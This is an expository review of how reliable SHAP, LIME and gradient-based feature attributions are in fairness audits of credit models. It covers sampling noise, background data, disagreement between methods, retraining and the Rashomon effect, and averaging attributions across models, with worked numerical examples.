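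An auditor can estimate the noise in an attribution without rerunning the whole calculation many times. Covert and Lee calculate a variance from the samples as they accumulate, which gives a confidence interval for each attribution. If the attribution to sex is 0.040 with a standard error of 0.020 after 1,000 samples, the 95% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.079, which is barely enough to conclude that the attribution is positive. With 4,000 samples, the standard error would be about 0.010, and the interval would run from roughly 0.020 to 0.060 if the estimate stayed the same. Covert and Lee also reduce the noise by pairing each sampled feature set with the set of all the features it leaves out.

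Many users care more about the ranking than the values. Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, tests each time it selects a feature whether a fresh set of copies would lead to the same choice. If the test gives a p-value $p$ above the chosen limit $\alpha$, the method increases the number of copies from $n$ to

$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_p$ are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ and $p$. With 1,000 copies, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $p = 0.20$, it would start again with about 3,800.

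*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests for SHAP and LIME that check whether each of the top $K$ features really ranks above those below it. A user can apply them to finished explanations or keep sampling until the ranking passes. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for the second use, because testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. The paper therefore uses a sequential test designed for repeated checking, and a second method that recalculates the required sample size for pairs of features whose order is unclear. The theory assumes that the features' estimates are independent and normally distributed. Kernel SHAP's estimates are mildly correlated, but the tests' error rates still stayed within the promised limits in experiments.

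None of these methods can rank two equally important features. Zhou and colleagues set a maximum number of copies because the program might otherwise never stop in such cases. An auditor could instead report the two features as tied.

According to *BayLIME*, querying the model takes up most of LIME's running time, and making fewer queries worsens the inconsistency between runs. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that remedies based on many repeated runs require a lot of computation.

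Fairness audits that compare group averages need less precise attributions for each person. If every attribution has a standard error of 0.02 and each explanation uses fresh random numbers, sampling adds a standard error of only 0.002 to an average over 100 people. But a refused applicant who receives a list of reasons gets only one explanation, so each attribution in it still has the full standard error of 0.02.

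### The choice of background data

SHAP attributions depend on the background data, and sampling more feature sets does not remove this effect. For a linear model, a feature's attribution is $w(x-\mu)$, its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for each £1,000 of income, and she earns £40,000. If the bank uses its approved customers as background data and they earn £50,000 on average, the attribution for her income is $0.01 \times (40-50) = -0.10$. If it uses all applicants and they average £35,000, the attribution is $0.01 \times (40-35) = +0.05$.

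An applicant may earn less than the approved customers but more than the average applicant. Her income then counts against her in an explanation that uses approved customers as the reference, and in her favour in one that uses the average applicant. Both explanations are correct. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, so setting absent features to zero, the mean or the median is also a choice that can change the attributions substantially.

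The comparison between groups is safer here. If group 1 earns $\bar x_1$ on average and group 2 earns $\bar x_2$, the difference in their average attributions is

$$w(\bar x_1-\mu)-w(\bar x_2-\mu)=w(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)$$

and the background average cancels. With group averages of £45,000 and £38,000, the richer background gives −0.05 and −0.12, while the poorer one gives +0.10 and +0.03. The difference is 0.07 both times. The same cancellation occurs in any model that adds up separate effects of the features, even if those effects are curved. Both groups must share the same background data, however. If the auditor compared each group with its own average, every group's average attribution would be zero and the difference would disappear.

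The cancellation fails when features interact, as income and postcode do in the earlier two-feature loan model. Each choice of baseline applicant splits that model's 9-point gap between the groups differently:

| Baseline applicant | Income's share | Postcode's share |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, south | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Low income, north | 4 | 5 |
| High income, south | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| High income, north | 2 | 7 |

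The total is always 9, because it depends only on the scores. When the background data include many applicants, the attributions are an average of these rows, so income's share must lie between 1.5 and 4 points. An auditor could safely say that postcode accounts for more of the gap than income, but income's share could be anything from a sixth to nearly half, depending on the background data.

*VARSHAP* (2025) treats SHAP's dependence on the comparison data as a flaw. In its experiment, changing a distant part of the data turned SHAP's attribution to one feature of an unchanged case from positive to negative, while LIME's attributions stayed more consistent. Part of the shift may come from the models, since the researchers trained new ones on the changed data. The criticism is also too strong, because SHAP compares a case with other cases, so its attributions should change when those cases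 do. SHAP would still be a poor choice for someone who only wanted to know how the model behaves close to one applicant.

### Random samples of background data

SHAP users often draw the background data at random from the training set, commonly 100 rows because SHAP's documentation suggests that number. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this practice on a neural network that predicted deaths among intensive care patients. They drew 100 random background sets at each of several sizes and used each set to explain the predictions for 13,476 patients.

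Larger background sets gave steadier results. The variance in the size of age's attributions, summed over the patients, fell from 153 with 100 background rows to 11 with 1,000. Rankings of the variables across all patients stabilised more slowly. When Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and compared the variables in each quarter, the average Jaccard index rose from 0.87 to 0.92. A stricter score based on neighbouring pairs of variables was lower, rising from 0.43 to 0.64. The most and least important variables kept their places better than those in the middle. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of background rows.

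Those rankings were averaged over thousands of patients. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement for individual decisions. They trained several kinds of model on four datasets and explained each prediction five times, with 100 new background rows each time. For one type of neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a lending dataset with ten features, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of all pairs of runs. On the smaller German Credit and Diabetes datasets, the feature that was most important on average ranked first in about 96–97% of explanations.

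Hwang and colleagues are cautious about attributing all of this variation to the background rows, because they could not fully control Kernel SHAP's sampling of feature sets. That sampling should have mattered little on Give Me Some Credit, though, because its ten features have 1,024 possible sets, which matches the budget for each explanation. Differences in background rows therefore probably explain much of the contrast with Patel's steadier results, since Patel seems to have kept the same 40 rows across repeats.

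The attributions moved very little in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. But features often had similar attributions, so a small shift could reverse their order, as when 0.101 and 0.100 become 0.100 and 0.101. If a lender reports only the top three reasons, these small shifts can produce different explanations. For one confident refusal in the German Credit dataset, the top three reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

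Choosing the background rows more carefully helped only somewhat. Compress then explain (CTE), which selects rows that together resemble the full training data, reduced disagreement about the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. Summarising the training data by a few cluster averages made the explanations much more repeatable but changed what they measured. For a decision tree on the lending data, Hwang and colleagues compared each method's top three features with those from the full training set. They counted a disagreement when the difference exceeded a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings. Cluster averages disagreed with the full training set in 89% of comparisons, and random rows in only 6%.

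Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation and reporting how much the results vary. A single run of explanations for 9,000 people took them about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days. A lender could reduce the computing time by repeating only the explanations it sends to refused applicants, or by using one justified set of background rows for everyone. A fixed set makes the explanations repeatable, but the lender should still check how much they would change with another reasonable set.

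### Outputs for people who do not exist

The unrealistic cases that SHAP creates when it fills in absent features can also affect the attributions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model with three features, the third being the product of the other two. If a case has the values 2, 3 and 6, replacing the 2 with 5 gives 5, 3 and 6, but the third value should then be 15. No such case appears in the training data, so the model's output for it may be almost arbitrary. LIME has the same problem when it changes features independently.

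This matters for fairness because protected attributes are often correlated with other inputs. In a hypothetical town, everyone in group 1 lives in the north and everyone in group 2 in the south. A lender's model receives race and postcode, approves everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 2. To explain an approval against a group 2 baseline, SHAP needs the model's output for a group 1 applicant in the south and a group 2 applicant in the north, neither of whom exists.

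If the model would approve the imaginary southern applicant and refuse the northern one, race receives the whole attribution. If it would do the opposite, postcode receives all of it. If it would treat both applicants the same, race and postcode receive half each. The model's decisions about real people are identical in all three cases, so nobody could tell from them whether the attribution to race was 1, 0 or one half.

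*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the same effect in an experiment. The researchers built models that agreed on realistic data but differed elsewhere, and their usual Shapley values were drastically different. Filling in absent features with values typical of similar people made the attributions less sensitive to such changes, but could introduce bias when features were highly correlated. The paper's own method, which restricts the calculation to regions with realistic data, stayed closer to the original values overall.

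The purpose of the audit determines whether the unrealistic outputs are a problem. A developer who wants to know how the program would respond to any input may find them useful. A regulator who wants to know how the lender treats its actual applicants has less reason to care about them, so should check how much the attributions depend on them.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They usually looked at the top features, their order and their signs. Almost all thought the raw values from different methods could not be compared.

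The researchers turned these answers into measures. For two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$, with $T_k(E)$ denoting the $k$ features that have the largest attributions regardless of sign, feature agreement is

$$\frac{|T_k(E_a)\cap T_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only shared features that hold the same rank in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Signed rank agreement requires both. Suppose two methods give these top three features for a loan decision:

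| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Debt (−) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Income (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Age (−) |

Feature agreement is 3/3, rank agreement is 1/3, sign agreement is 2/3 and signed rank agreement is 0. Reporting only that the methods "agree on the top three features" would be accurate but would omit their disagreement about whether the applicant's age helped her.

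Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets: LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case. Where a method used sampling, they ran it until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement between methods.

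For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on German Credit, which has 20 features instead of seven, and greater still for news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over patches of the image, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 over individual pixels.

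Some pairs consistently agreed on the tabular data. The plain gradient matched SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input matched Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The linear loan model shows why. Its weight is 0.01, the applicant's income is 40 (in thousands of pounds) and the background average is 50:

| Method | Attribution to income | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
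| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.01 | Effect of another £1,000 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 | 0.40 | Effect of her income compared with no income |
| SHAP | −0.10 | Effect of her income compared with the background average |

This example has no sampling noise or unrealistic cases, and each method calculates its own quantity exactly. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of several conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties a user prefers. Auditors can often choose based on the question they need to answer. Someone comparing an applicant with typical applicants needs the SHAP figure, while someone advising her on how a pay rise would affect her score needs the gradient.

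When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve them, 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or came from people who did not know what to do. A lender could therefore choose the explanation method that makes its model look fairest.

A common suggestion is to trust features on which several methods agree. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and a version of SHAP for decision trees on German Credit. The three methods gave similar results for loan duration, credit amount and checking account status, which the paper treats as a practical sign of robustness. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because two of the methods estimate Shapley values, and methods that share an assumption about absent features can make the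 same error. Disagreement between methods may point to interactions between features or to regions with little data.

### Nearly identical cases

Two applicants who are almost the same may receive very different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring this with a local Lipschitz ratio:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

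Here $x'$ is a case within distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and $\phi$ is the list of attributions. The ratio measures how much the explanation changes per unit of change in the case, using the nearby case where this change is largest. No particular value counts as acceptable, so the researchers used the ratio only to compare methods.

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and used an optimisation program to search for the worst nearby case. They tested LIME and SHAP explanations of random forests on several standard datasets. COMPAS mostly has categories, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, so for that dataset they used a logistic regression model and compared real defendants among about 600 test cases. They also tested seven methods on handwritten digits. Small changes affected all the methods, and those that work by altering inputs were generally less stable than those based on gradients.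 In one test, they changed a photograph of a dog too slightly for most people to see. The model's probability moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient explanation looked very different.

These results may understate or overstate the problem. The search tried only 40 nearby cases for LIME and SHAP because both methods are slow, so it probably missed some of the worst ones. But LIME's sampling noise can inflate the ratio. If chance makes two runs differ by 0.02 and the cases are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 20 even when the model treats both cases identically. The experiments did not separate these effects.

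Patel (2026) rounded people's ages to the middle of a few broad bands, kept the model the same, and compared the changes in attributions with the noise between repeated runs. With three bands of equal width, the typical attribution to age changed by 0.0215 with Kernel SHAP, 59 times the noise, and by 0.0073 with LIME, about three times the noise. With five or ten bands, LIME's changes were no larger than its noise. Rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

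Part of the change in SHAP values was a correct response to different inputs. Patel proved that, for Kernel SHAP, rounding ages in this way is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of the rounded age, with the background ages rounded too.

### When the model itself changes sharply

A large ratio of attribution change to input change is a defect only if the explanation changes more than the model's behaviour does. In the two-feature loan model, a northern applicant who earns £34,900 scores 60, while one who earns £35,100 scores 90. SHAP attributes 0 points to income and 10 to postcode for the first applicant, and 25 and 15 for the second. The attributions move by $\sqrt{25^2+5^2}\approx 25.5$ points over £200, or about 127 points per £1,000, while the score moves by 150 points per £1,000. The explanation is unstable because the lender has a sharp income threshold, which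 an auditor would want to know about.

Suppose two northern applicants earn £36,000 and £36,200. The model gives both 90 points and would respond in the same way to any change in their income or postcode. If a method attributed 25 points to income for one and 18 for the other, the difference would be an error. Equal scores alone would not prove this, because a model that used debt only for applicants under 30 might give a 29-year-old and a 30-year-old the same score for different reasons. The auditor therefore has to change the inputs and compare the model's responses.

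Two theoretical results support this distinction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that an explanation much more sensitive than its model must be inaccurate for some nearby case. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives an upper limit on the Lipschitz ratio for SmoothGrad and for a variant of LIME that makes small continuous changes to the case:

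$$L=\frac{\text{steepest slope of the model}}{2\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of those changes. A steeper model permits less stable explanations. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the limit, but the explanation then describes a wider region and may blur a threshold that matters to the applicant. *φ-Table* (2025) similarly notes that smoothing can make explanations less sensitive without keeping them faithful.

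Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see every input that affects the output, including those with erratic effects. Someone using the model to learn about the world may want an explanation that is more stable than the model and includes only the inputs the model uses consistently.

*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that a method which gave every case the same explanation would be perfectly stable, however wrong it was. For example, a program that always attributed zero to race would pass every test of repeatability, even if the lender refused people because of their race. Fixing the random seed can also mislead, because LIME then returns the same list of features each time, including any it selected by chance.

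## How attributions vary when the model is retrained

A lender that retrains its model may find that postcode has replaced income as the most important feature, although nothing about its applicants has changed. This can happen even if both sets of attributions are exact, because the two models differ.

### Many models, one dataset

Several models usually fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If $L(f)$ is model $f$'s average error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, the Rashomon set is

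$$R_\epsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

*VAR* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that noisy data lead to large Rashomon sets and that finite data make several indistinguishably good models inevitable. Developers can unintentionally move from one good model to another. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists ways this can happen, including a new random seed, a fresh sample of the training data, and different choices of features or model type.

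A linear model with two features shows why correlation matters. Suppose a lender predicts a repayment score from an applicant's income and the house prices in her postcode. Both are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The best weights are 1 and 1, and the remaining error has a variance of 1. Moving an amount $a$ of weight from house prices to income raises the mean squared error by

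$$E\bigl[(a x_1 - a x_2)^2\bigr] = 2a^2(1-\rho)$$

With a correlation of 0.9, changing the weights to 1.3 for income and 0.7 for house prices raises the error from 1 to only 1.018. Swapping the two weights gives the same error. If the features were uncorrelated, either change would raise the error to 1.18. Raising both weights by 0.3 at a correlation of 0.9 would increase the error to 1.34. The data therefore determine the sum of the weights much more precisely than its division between the features.

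When two features are correlated, chance variation in the training sample can decide which one looks more important. With $n$ training cases, an error variance of $\sigma_e^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the features, the estimated difference between their weights has a variance of about $2\sigma_e^2/(n(1-\rho))$. If the true weights are 1.05 and 0.95 and the lender has 1,000 cases, the model ranks the features in the wrong order in about 24% of samples when the correlation is 0.9, and in about 1% when it is zero. Ten times as much data would reduce the 24% to 1%. If the true weights were equal, the order would depend on the sample no matter how much data the lender had.

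### How boosted trees pick a favourite

Gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when two features are correlated, whichever one the first tree happens to use gains a lasting advantage. That tree removes much of the signal the two features share. Both are then less useful to later trees, but the first feature keeps a slight edge, which accumulates over many trees.

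One simulation used five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the top feature's share of importance grew as trees were added. The share stayed flat when the same number of trees was divided among independently trained models and the results were averaged. A larger model can therefore make a feature ranking less reproducible. In a related simulation, a single model of about 15,000 trees had the least stable rankings of all the methods compared.

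### The Attribution Impossibility

*The Attribution Impossibility*, published by the same three researchers in May 2026, proves that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP value.

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
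- It is stable if it stays the same whichever model the training procedure produces.
- It is complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that training can produce one model in which income matters more than house prices and another in which house prices matter more. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two features first, say income. Because it is stable, it must also put income first for the second model. But to be faithful to that model, it must put house prices first, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking starts with house prices.

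The researchers wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The core theorem assumes only the premise. While translating their other results into Lean, they found and corrected two contradictions in their original assumptions. The proof is short because the premise contains most of the argument, and Lean can't check whether that premise holds for a particular lender's data.

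The premise also requires very little. It would hold even if only one model in a million reversed the order, which wouldn't matter to an auditor. The paper concludes that either order is equally likely by also assuming symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method favours neither, each should come first half the time. The paper describes reversals as inevitable at any correlation above zero, but its argument for this relies on the same symmetry, so correlated features that differ in importance may keep their order.

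### How often two models disagree

For features of unequal importance, the chance of a reversal depends on the size of the difference relative to its variation between models. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in importance across retrained models and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If the differences are roughly normal, the share of models that reverse the average order is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

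where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that rank the two features in opposite orders, is then $2p(1-p)$.

| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Models that put the more important feature first | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 1.96 | 97.5% | 5% |

*The Attribution Impossibility* compares the formula for $p$ with results for 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. The formula was accurate when $\Delta/\sigma$ was at least 0.5. For the 674 pairs below that threshold, it predicted that 40% of models would reverse the order, but only 18% did. The paper treats this as a harmless overestimate, yet the order of these pairs should be the closest to random. Perhaps the models hardly use many of these features, so their attributions tie at zero instead of reversing order.

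A survey of 77 public datasets gives some idea of how common reversals are. The researchers trained 20 gradient boosting models on each dataset with XGBoost, changing the random seed each time. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had its order reversed in more than 10% of the models, meaning at least 3 of the 20. With a split of 3 to 17, about 27% of pairs of models order the two features differently. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

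A dataset counts toward the 68% if even one pair is unreliable, so the figure is little guide to the rest of its ranking. The share is 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the others, partly because more features make more pairs. In a separate test, only 10 of the 91 pairs in the Adult data were unstable, compared with 47 of 190 in German Credit. The paper calls 68% a lower bound because 20 models will miss many borderline cases. But checking many pairs also produces false alarms. A pair whose true reversal rate is 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unreliable, and with ten such pairs, if they were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false alarm.

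The clearest example comes from a breast cancer dataset, where the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 models, these two features swapped places in the importance ranking at a rate of 48%. Average area and the average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but swapped at a rate of only 2%, because one is clearly more important. Each model had its own test set as well as its own seed, which inflated the number of unstable pairs. With one fixed test set, that number fell from 162 to 102, out of 435 pairs.

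Sampling noise in the explanations seems to account for a small part of the variation between retrained models. When the researchers trained 20 neural networks on this dataset and explained them with Kernel SHAP, 87% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 11% when they explained a single network 20 times with new background data.

### Income against debt

The main credit example in *The Attribution Impossibility* is a model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. Depending on the training seed, a refused applicant might be told that her income is too low or that her debts are too high for her income. The paper suggests that each feature could be the top factor about half the time.

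Its own simulation found less disagreement. Across 25 models, two features with a correlation of 0.99 switched order 8% of the time. Income and credit score, with a correlation of 0.98, never switched. In real data on 32,581 loans made through Lending Club, an American lending platform, all three correlated pairs kept their order.

Instability also doesn't rise steadily with correlation. In the paper's example of refusal letters, 20% of the reasons changed between models at a correlation of 0.3, none changed at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% changed at 0.9. The researchers' explanation is that the gap in importance was large enough at moderate correlations to outweigh the noise. For that to explain the pattern, the gap would have to be smaller at 0.3 than at 0.5, but they don't report the gaps. In another of their simulations, also with a correlation of 0.7, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have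 received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. That simulation included five similar kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses, so there were more near-ties. Many of the changes would have mattered little to the applicant, since the most common was between salary and bonus.

When two features are highly correlated, it is unclear how far apart their true weights must be for their ranking to be stable. Two tables in the paper cover a correlation of 0.9. Both show that the order is close to random when the weights are equal or nearly equal (1.05 and 0.95), and that it never reverses when they are 1.5 and 0.5. For weights of 1.1 and 0.9, however, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and the other gives zero, and the tables disagree up to a difference of 0.7. It is safe to conclude only that rankings become stable somewhere between a difference of 0.1 and a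 difference of 1.

Filling in absent features with values typical of similar people does not restore a stable order either, at least when the features have equal causal effects and symmetric causal positions, but it can make the reversals less important. Suppose an applicant is one standard deviation above average on both income and house prices, and the model has weights of 1.3 and 0.7. SHAP values that ignore the correlation are 1.3 and 0.7, while values that account for a correlation of 0.9 are 1.03 and 0.97. Swapping the weights reverses both orders, but an auditor who reads the values as well as the ranks would see that the second pair was nearly tied to begin with.

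### Coin flips in a fairness audit

The paper applies its result to an auditor who checks whether a proxy for a protected attribute ranks above a legitimate feature. If the two features are correlated and have similar average importance across retrained models, an auditor who examines a single model will find the proxy ranked first with a probability close to one half, so two auditors who each retrain the model may disagree.

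"Similar" has to mean nearly equal. The theorem's formal condition for one model is a gap smaller than $z_\alpha\sigma$, which is $1.96\sigma$ at the usual 5% level. With a gap that large, 97.5% of models would give the same order and two auditors would disagree only 5% of the time. The order is effectively a coin flip only when the gap is about a tenth of $\sigma$ or less.

The theorem is also about the order of features, which an auditor may not need. In the lending example, house prices have a weight of 0.7 in one model, where they rank second, and 1.3 in the other, where they rank first. Both models rely on them heavily, so an auditor who asked whether house prices had a substantial effect would answer yes each time. The role of chance in the ranking matters to an auditor who uses a rule such as "object if the proxy is among the top three features".

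For several protected attributes, the paper multiplies the probabilities, which gives a single audit of three attributes a one-in-eight chance of getting the direction right for all the proxies. The calculation assumes that the three orders are independent, although they come from the same model. It also assumes that a right direction exists, which is doubtful if each proxy is exactly as important as its rival.

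### Auditing a model and auditing a training procedure

Two retrained models can have different attributions that are both correct. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well. It also cites Brunet and colleagues (2022), who found that the same feature can have attributions of opposite sign in models with nearly identical accuracy.

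Such differences may matter to the people the models judge. Suppose group 1 exceeds group 2 by 0.2 standard deviations in income and by 0.8 in local house prices. The gap in average score is $1.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.82$ for the model that gives more weight to income, and 1.18 for the model that gives more weight to house prices. The two are equally accurate, but the second is worse for group 2, and the change in attributions correctly shows why.

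At other times, only the explanation differs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares attributions between models that make the same prediction for the same case, and warns that low agreement is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. Two models might give each real applicant the same score and differ only on the unrealistic cases that SHAP creates. An auditor can check for this by comparing the models' scores and fairness gaps on real applicants.

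The effect of instability on an audit therefore depends on what the auditor is examining. If a regulator wants to know whether the model now in use relies on postcode, only that model matters. Its attributions are not wrong just because another seed would have produced a different model. The regulator can ask the lender to keep the exact model and its background data. *The Attribution Impossibility* acknowledges that a fixed procedure with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking. The theorem is a reason not to audit a retrained copy in place of the original.

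If the regulator wants to know whether the lender's way of building models tends to produce reliance on postcode, testing one model is not enough. The lender may also replace that model next month, and a clean report on the old model would not cover the new one. In one simulation, researchers retrained a model 50 times, adding 5% noise to the data each time. The correlation between the new feature ranking and the original one fell to 0.65 by the tenth round and 0.18 by the thirty-first. Few lenders' data would deteriorate that fast, but the result shows why an audit needs to record the date and model version.

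Fixing the seed does not make conclusions about the procedure more reliable. XGBoost gives identical models for every seed if the user turns off its random sampling of rows and columns. When the researchers turned this sampling off and trained on different 80% samples of the data instead, 45 pairs of features were still unstable, compared with 67 when the randomness came from XGBoost. A lender with a fixed seed would see the same instability when its data changed.

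Retraining can also undermine advice to applicants. Suppose the lender approves scores of −0.2 or more, and an applicant has an average income but lives where house prices are half a standard deviation below average. Under the model that gives more weight to income, she scores −0.35 and needs to raise her income by 0.12 standard deviations. If the lender switches to the other model before she reapplies, she will need to raise it by 0.64. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2020), cited in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, found that counterfactual recommendations from one model can fail under another that is just as good.

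### Averaging over 25 models

To describe a training procedure, an auditor can train several models and average their attributions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads call this DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. In its simplest form, the auditor trains $M$ models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results. For each pair of features, the auditor then calculates

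$$Z = \frac{|\bar\varphi_j - \bar\varphi_k|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between models. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the auditor reports a tie. With 25 models and a standard deviation of 0.10, an average difference of 0.02 gives $Z = 1$ and a tie, while a difference of 0.06 gives $Z = 3$ and a ranking.

Averaging attributions over several models gives up completeness in exchange for stability. In simulations with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate among correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the explanations of one model did not change the flip rate, because it gives no information about how other models would behave.

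The paper recommends at least 25 models, but the number needed depends on the size of the gap $\Delta$ relative to $\sigma$. To keep the chance of a reversed average at 5%, the auditor needs about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. That is 11 models when $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.5, but 120 when it is 0.15, as it was for perimeter and area in the breast cancer data. Averages over 25 models still reversed that pair 29.8% of the time. The paper reports that this fell to zero with 50 models, but there were only 50 to choose from, so every average probably used the same 50.

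A fuller version of DASH trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones and averages up to 30 that rely on different features. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues report a stability score of 0.925 for this version, 0.862 for plain averaging over seeds and 0.376 for the usual practice of explaining the single best model. Varying the settings this much may not suit an audit. An auditor who wants to know what a lender's procedure tends to produce should vary only what the lender would vary, because settings the lender never uses could change the answer.

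Ties also create a problem for fairness audits. The paper suggests reporting the total importance of a correlated group and describing its members as interchangeable. They may be interchangeable for predicting repayment, but if one is income and the other is a proxy for race, the auditor wants to know how the importance is divided between them. A better report would give the proxy's own average attribution and its range across models. Because DASH averages absolute values, it can also hide a feature's opposite effects on two groups.

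### The refused applicant

DASH changes the explanation but not the deployed model. *The Attribution Impossibility* presents this as an advantage and suggests that lenders could use the averaged ranking in the reasons they must give refused applicants. But an applicant can object that only one of the 25 models was used to decide her application.

In the lending example, the two explanations can imply opposite decisions. Suppose the lender uses the model with weights of 1.3 for income and 0.7 for house prices, and still approves scores of −0.2 or more. An applicant is half a standard deviation below average on income and half a standard deviation above on house prices. Her attributions are −0.65 and +0.35, so her score is −0.30 and the lender refuses her. If the average weights across 25 models are 1 and 1, her averaged attributions are −0.5 and +0.5. These add up to 0, which is a passing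 score, so they don't explain the refusal.

The attributions for an individual decision should come from the model that made it. The other models are still informative because they show that the refusal itself depended on an arbitrary choice, which a stable explanation would hide from the applicant. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes how an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Black and colleagues called this problem a "crisis of justifiability" in 2022.

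A lender could avoid the conflict by basing its decisions on the average output of the 25 models. The Shapley value of an average output is the average of the Shapley values, provided the background data are the same. The averaged attributions would then be the exact reasons for the score, and the applicant above would get her loan. According to Caraker and colleagues, Paillard and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend explaining one large ensemble instead of combining explanations from separate models. Caraker and colleagues reply that a single ensemble did not remove the instability in their tests, and that their largest boosted model made it worse. But that model's trees were trained in sequence, and an average of independently trained models would not have the same weakness. The main drawback is having to run 25 models for every decision.

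### The range across good models

An auditor can report how much a feature's importance varies across the Rashomon set instead of reporting an average. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) formalised this approach and, as Caraker and colleagues note, found that importance can vary widely within the set. Laberge and colleagues (2023) looked for where good models agree. *The Attribution Impossibility* cites their conclusion that rankings across such models are inherently partial, with some pairs of features left unranked.

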